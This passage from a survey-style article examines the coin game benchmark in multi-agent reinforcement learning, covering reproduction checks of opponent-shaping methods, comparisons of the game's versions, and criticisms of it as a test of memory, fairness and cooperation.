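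Lee and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since leaving out two methods gave DUOS two fewer rivals. But leaving out a method that failed its check is fairer than entering a broken copy and beating it. They also confirmed older results that did not favour DUOS. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA with exact derivatives averaged −1.04 and naive learners −1.98, almost exactly the published values, and a version of POLA that uses exact returns matched its developers' program.

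*Best Response Shaping* provides the best outside check of POLA in the coin game. Four of its six POLA players cooperated with themselves, and the average was 0.23 points per step, about 70% of the maximum, which Zhao and colleagues' players nearly reached. This partly confirms Zhao and colleagues' result and comes from a team that was promoting a rival method.

The LOQA and Advantage Alignment teams do not appear to have replied publicly to the failed checks. Researchers have continued to use Advantage Alignment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to train language models, citing its performance in complex games and its modest computing needs. This shows confidence in the method but does not repeat the coin game experiment. An independent rerun of both methods' coin game programs, with more than three runs each, would test whether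 the results hold. It would take little computing time, since the slower of the two trains in a couple of hours at most.

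## Comparisons of the game's versions and criticism of it as a test

Researchers have used the name "coin game" for games with quite different rules, and a rerun can confirm an earlier score only if it uses the same rules. The table lists six versions. Pax is the software that Khan and colleagues released with Shaper. The last column gives the points the collector gains for any coin, followed by the points the owner loses if the coin is mismatched. A dash marks an unconfirmed setting.

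| Version | Board | Coins | If both players reach a coin | Players see | Episode | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5×5 | One at a time, random colour, after a random wait | – | Whole board | Random length, 500 steps on average; fixed length in tests | 1, −2 |
| LOLA | 3×3, wraps around | One, alternating colours | Red collects it (a bug) | Whole board | More than 50 steps | 1, −2 |
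| POLA | 3×3, wraps around | One, alternating colours | Bug corrected | Whole board | 50 steps | 1, −2 |
| D3C | 5×5 | – | – | Whole board | 500 steps | 1, −2 |
| Melting Pot | Walled room | Appear over time in either colour | – | Image of their surroundings | – | 1, −2 |
| Pax and JaxMARL | 3×3, wraps around | One of each colour, replaced by the same colour | Both collect it | Whole board | Set by the user | 1, −2 |

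The scoring varies between papers, though less than the other rules do. The Advantage Alignment paper gives a penalty of 3, and *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has no penalty. Researchers also change settings when they reuse someone else's program. Stastny and colleagues ran LOLA with its developers' code, but used 40-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.96. On the one-coin board, this change in the discount factor reduces the loss due to permanent retaliation from 8 points to 3.

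### Why scores from different versions cannot be compared

Scores from different versions of the game are not directly comparable. On a three-by-three board with one coin, a player who scores 10 points in 50 steps has 60% of the maximum, since perfect cooperators would score nearly 17 each. On a five-by-five board with one coin, 10 is the maximum. On the Pax board, which has a coin of each colour, 10 is just under 30% of the maximum. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's game, where a cooperator collects a coin about once every 25 steps, perfect players would average only 2 points.

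Dividing each score by the maximum helps, but a player who learns to cooperate on the Pax board has still resisted a much weaker temptation to defect than one who does so on the one-coin board. On the one-coin board, a cooperator has to wait while its partner fetches a coin. By the estimates in the theory section, a player with a cooperative partner can nearly double its score there, from 0.33 to 0.64 points per step, by taking every coin. On the Pax board, a cooperator always has a coin of its own to go for. The nearer of the two coins is usually only one step away, so a player who takes both colours collects roughly 0.8 coins per step, about a fifth more than it would by cooperating.

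A paper could prevent most of these misunderstandings by reporting how many matching and mismatched coins each player collected per step. From these four numbers, a reader can work out both players' scores and own-colour rates, and see whether one exploited the other. The reader also needs the settings in the table, the squares where new coins can appear, and the maximum score they imply. Listing the result of every training run also helps, because an average can hide two different kinds of player, as it did in the *Best Response Shaping* test of POLA.

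### Whether the game needs memory

Khan and colleagues conclude that the coin game is inadequate for studying interactions in which cooperating takes many moves, because the Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper against naive learners. This surprised them because the Good Shepherd has no memory, so it should have no way of knowing whether its partner has just taken one of its coins.

They attribute this to the board, which often shows what has just happened. In their example, two players and a coin are on the same square. A player who steps onto a coin collects it, so a coin can lie under a player only if it has just appeared there. Unless this is an unlikely starting position, the players must have reached the previous coin together, and its replacement must have landed beneath them. Because the replacement has the same colour as the coin they took, a red coin under both players means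 that Blue has just taken a red coin.

This disproves the strict claim that the board contains no information about the past, but the position is rare. Both players have to reach a coin together, and the replacement then lands on their square only one time in nine. This position alone can therefore hardly explain the Good Shepherd's score.

A simpler explanation may be that there are two coins on the board. Suppose Red always heads for blue coins, and Blue is one step from a blue coin and one step from a red one. Taking either coin earns Blue 1 point, but taking the blue one also stops Red from getting it, which would lose Blue 2 points. The blue coin is therefore worth 3 points to Blue and the red coin only 1, so Blue learns to go for blue coins and leave the red ones, even though Red remembers nothing and never retaliates. This would also fit Shaper's results, because Shaper took mostly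 its partner's coins while the partner appears to have taken mostly its own.

If this explanation is right, the criticism applies less to the version with one coin, which LOLA and POLA used. In that version, Blue can only take the coin on the board or leave it, so it never has to choose between a blue coin and a red one. The alternating colours reveal the colour of the last coin, but not who collected it.

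The criticism also depends on the partner. A naive learner's weights record how the other player has treated it. The weights of a partner that has finished learning no longer change, so a player facing it has to keep the record itself, as amTFT did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament. A direct test would be to train POLA or LOQA players without memory on the one-coin board. If they still cooperated with each other and resisted a constant defector, the criticism would apply to that version as well.

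### The "in the Matrix" games

As an alternative, Khan and colleagues built smaller versions of Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games on an eight-by-eight grid. Each player collects two kinds of token, which stand for cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma version. A player with at least one token is ready to interact, and either player can start the interaction by firing a beam at a ready partner. The tokens determine the payoffs. For example, a player with one cooperate token and three defect tokens counts as cooperating with a probability of 25%. Both players freeze for five steps and see each other's tokens, then restart from new positions.

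Unlike in the coin game, players in the game Khan and colleagues used see only part of the grid and have to commit to a choice over many moves before finding out what their partner has chosen. Khan and colleagues also placed the tokens at random, because they had found signs that players could otherwise manage without memory.

The results only partly support these games as better tests of memory. The scores are averages per episode against a naive learner.

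| Player | Prisoner's dilemma: player | Prisoner's dilemma: partner | Matching pennies: player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 | 0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 | 0.11 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 0.00 |
| Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 | −0.10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma version, the Good Shepherd earned nearly three times as much as a naive learner and slightly more than M-FOS, which has a memory. Shaper, which also has a memory, did better than both, so memory was useful, but a player could induce a good deal of cooperation without it. The Good Shepherd failed completely only in matching pennies. In that game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so it tests memory but not cooperation.

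Results again depended on the partner. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, could steer a learner, but when Khan and colleagues paired two Good Shepherds in the prisoner's dilemma version, both earned nothing.

### Whether the game tests disagreement about fairness

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues raise a different objection in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021. In the coin game, two players who take only matching coins achieve the highest total score and share it equally, so someone who cares about the total and someone who cares about equality would recommend the same behaviour. Two companies could therefore train their agents separately, without discussing what is fair, and the agents would still agree on what counts as cooperation. Companies negotiating a price or a division of work have no such obvious solution.

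The draft describes the game as having a single cooperative outcome, which is slightly too strong. If Red grabbed every coin a fifth of the time and cooperated otherwise, while Blue always cooperated, Red would average 0.39 points per step and Blue 0.21, by the estimates in the theory section. Blue would prefer an equal split, but it would still do better than under mutual defection, and any improvement for Blue would make Red worse off. Patient players could sustain this arrangement by threatening to defect. The equal split stands out because the game is symmetric, which is how Stastny and colleagues frame the argument in their later paper.

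To remove this obvious solution, they used an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The first player's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Bach together gives the higher total payoff, while choosing Stravinsky together gives both players the same payoff. Alternating between the two gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This maximizes the product of their payoffs, which is another common standard of fairness. Neither player gains by choosing differently from the other, so the game is not a social dilemma and any failure must come from a lack of coordination.

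Stastny and colleagues' draft reports 40 training runs of LOLA on the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game. Players who had trained together nearly always settled on Bach, Stravinsky or alternation, and averaged 2.69 and 1.34. When the researchers paired players from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. LOLA has no built-in standard of fairness, so each run had settled on its own convention. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA players from different runs cooperated.

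With amTFT, the designer chooses the standard for cooperation. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the players' total reward and others to maximise that total minus a penalty for inequality.

| Standards of the two agents | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality, same or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
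| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with the same standard did well even when they came from different runs, while agents with different standards never coordinated. One reason is that the partner gained nothing by choosing the other composer, so amTFT detected no defection, and it had no other rule for changing its behaviour.

### An unequal coin game

The same disagreement can arise in the asymmetric coin game that Stastny and colleagues used to test amTFT. In this version, a shared coin and a separate coin appear at the same time. Both players have to step onto the shared coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the separate one.

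Because amTFT retaliated against attempts at a fairer split, the researchers also tried a more flexible agent that accepts several standards. Before treating a move as defection, this agent checks whether the partner is following another standard on its own list. If so, it chooses a standard from the list again. The table gives scores on a scale where 1 is the best outcome by either standard.

| First player | Second maximises the total | Second penalises inequality | Second accepts either |
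|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, making either player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. But a flexible agent always gives way to a partner that accepts only one standard, so each player has a reason to be stubborn. Stastny and colleagues show that this conflict is hard to escape. If each player in Bach or Stravinsky insists on the agreement it prefers and backs it with a strategy that is part of an equilibrium, the first player can get at most 2 and the second at most 1, because neither can gain by departing from the other's equilibrium. An agent that lets a stubborn partner get more than this can be exploited.

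The evidence that LOLA players can disagree about fairness comes mainly from Bach or Stravinsky. It is weaker in the unequal coin game, where nearly all LOLA runs produced roughly equal splits. The researchers therefore labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total as following the other standard. Pairing players across these two groups caused little additional failure, as expected given how little the groups differed. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither player learned to collect coins.

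In the ordinary coin game, LOLA and amTFT players from separate runs typically cooperated. This supports the objection by suggesting that success with an unfamiliar partner in the coin game is weak evidence of success in games without an obvious fair split. Lerer and Peysakhovich had anticipated the problem but left the question of how to split the gains to later work. Researchers can study it by making the coin game unequal, for example with red coins twice as common as blue ones. Two cooperators would still achieve the highest total, but Blue might consider an occasional red coin fair compensation.

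### Two players, a visible board and no messages

The coin game has only two players, so a player who loses a coin knows who took it and can retaliate against that player alone. In a larger group, a player who retaliates by no longer contributing to a shared resource hurts everyone who depends on it, including those who cooperated. Reciprocity can therefore work in the coin game but fail in a group. The five-player games that Eccles and colleagues used to test their imitators can reveal this failure, whereas a larger coin-game board cannot because it still has only two players.

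In most versions, the fully visible board also makes reciprocity easier, because a player sees every pickup and only has to remember it. Melting Pot restricts the player's view, so the player must judge a partner whose behaviour it sees only some of the time.

Coin-game players also cannot make promises, explain a retaliation or propose a split. A player can signal its intentions only by what it collects, which is slow and easy to misread. Lerer and Peysakhovich call explicit signalling an important next step for agents like amTFT, especially with human partners. In a draft, Stastny and colleagues propose a simple procedure in which each agent announces the standards of fairness it would accept. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared standard at random. Otherwise, each uses a default policy. This would have prevented the failures between flexible agents, but a stubborn agent could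 still gain by announcing only the standard it prefers.

A less obvious limitation is that the players usually know too much about each other's interests. In the ordinary coin game, a player can work out its partner's rewards by swapping the two colours in its own. Stastny and colleagues also assume in their experiments that each player knows the other's rewards, but they point out that real parties may have reasons to misreport what they want.

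### Why researchers still use it, and what they use besides

The coin game takes little computation to run. In speed tests by Rutherford and colleagues, it ran more than twice as fast as STORM, their collection of games in the style of "in the Matrix". The difference in training time is much greater. Khan and colleagues needed about five days on eight graphics processors to train one method on their prisoner's dilemma grid game, whereas LOQA and Advantage Alignment train on the smallest coin-game board in a couple of hours at most on a single processor. A research group with a small budget can therefore do the repeated runs needed to check that results reproduce.

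The coin game's incentives are also simple enough to check by hand, which makes some mistakes easy to find. For example, players who ignore colour average zero, and knowing this is enough to spot the inconsistencies in the Reciprocator and status-quo papers. Few readers could check a game with beams, tokens and a restricted view this way.

Some new methods still fail in the coin game. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), DUOS steered naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but not in the coin game, a weakness that tests on two-choice games alone would not have exposed. POLA and LOQA players had already come close to the maximum in the smallest coin game, but the DUOS result shows that success in a two-choice game may not carry over even to a slightly larger one.

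Recent work mostly uses the coin game alongside other tests. The DUOS preprint adds matching pennies, Stag Hunt (in which players do best by taking a joint risk) and Chicken (in which both lose heavily if neither gives way). It names two larger games, Harvest and Cleanup, as next steps. In Harvest, players share apples that grow back slowly if the group takes too many, and in Cleanup, they must keep a river clean for apples to grow.

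Rutherford and colleagues include the coin game in JaxMARL but leave it out of the minimum set of environments they recommend for games with mixed motives. They recommend STORM's versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies instead, citing Khan and colleagues' criticism. Several people worked on both projects, so this is not an independent judgement. Rutherford and colleagues also cite a review of 75 papers on multi-agent learning, half of which used only one test environment and another 30% only two. Researchers who replaced the coin game with STORM and used nothing else would still be relying on a single environment.

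Language models have also played the coin game, as part of VS-Bench. Players can't send each other messages in the coin game, so *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses another game, Trust-and-Split, in which the models have to talk to each other to do well together.
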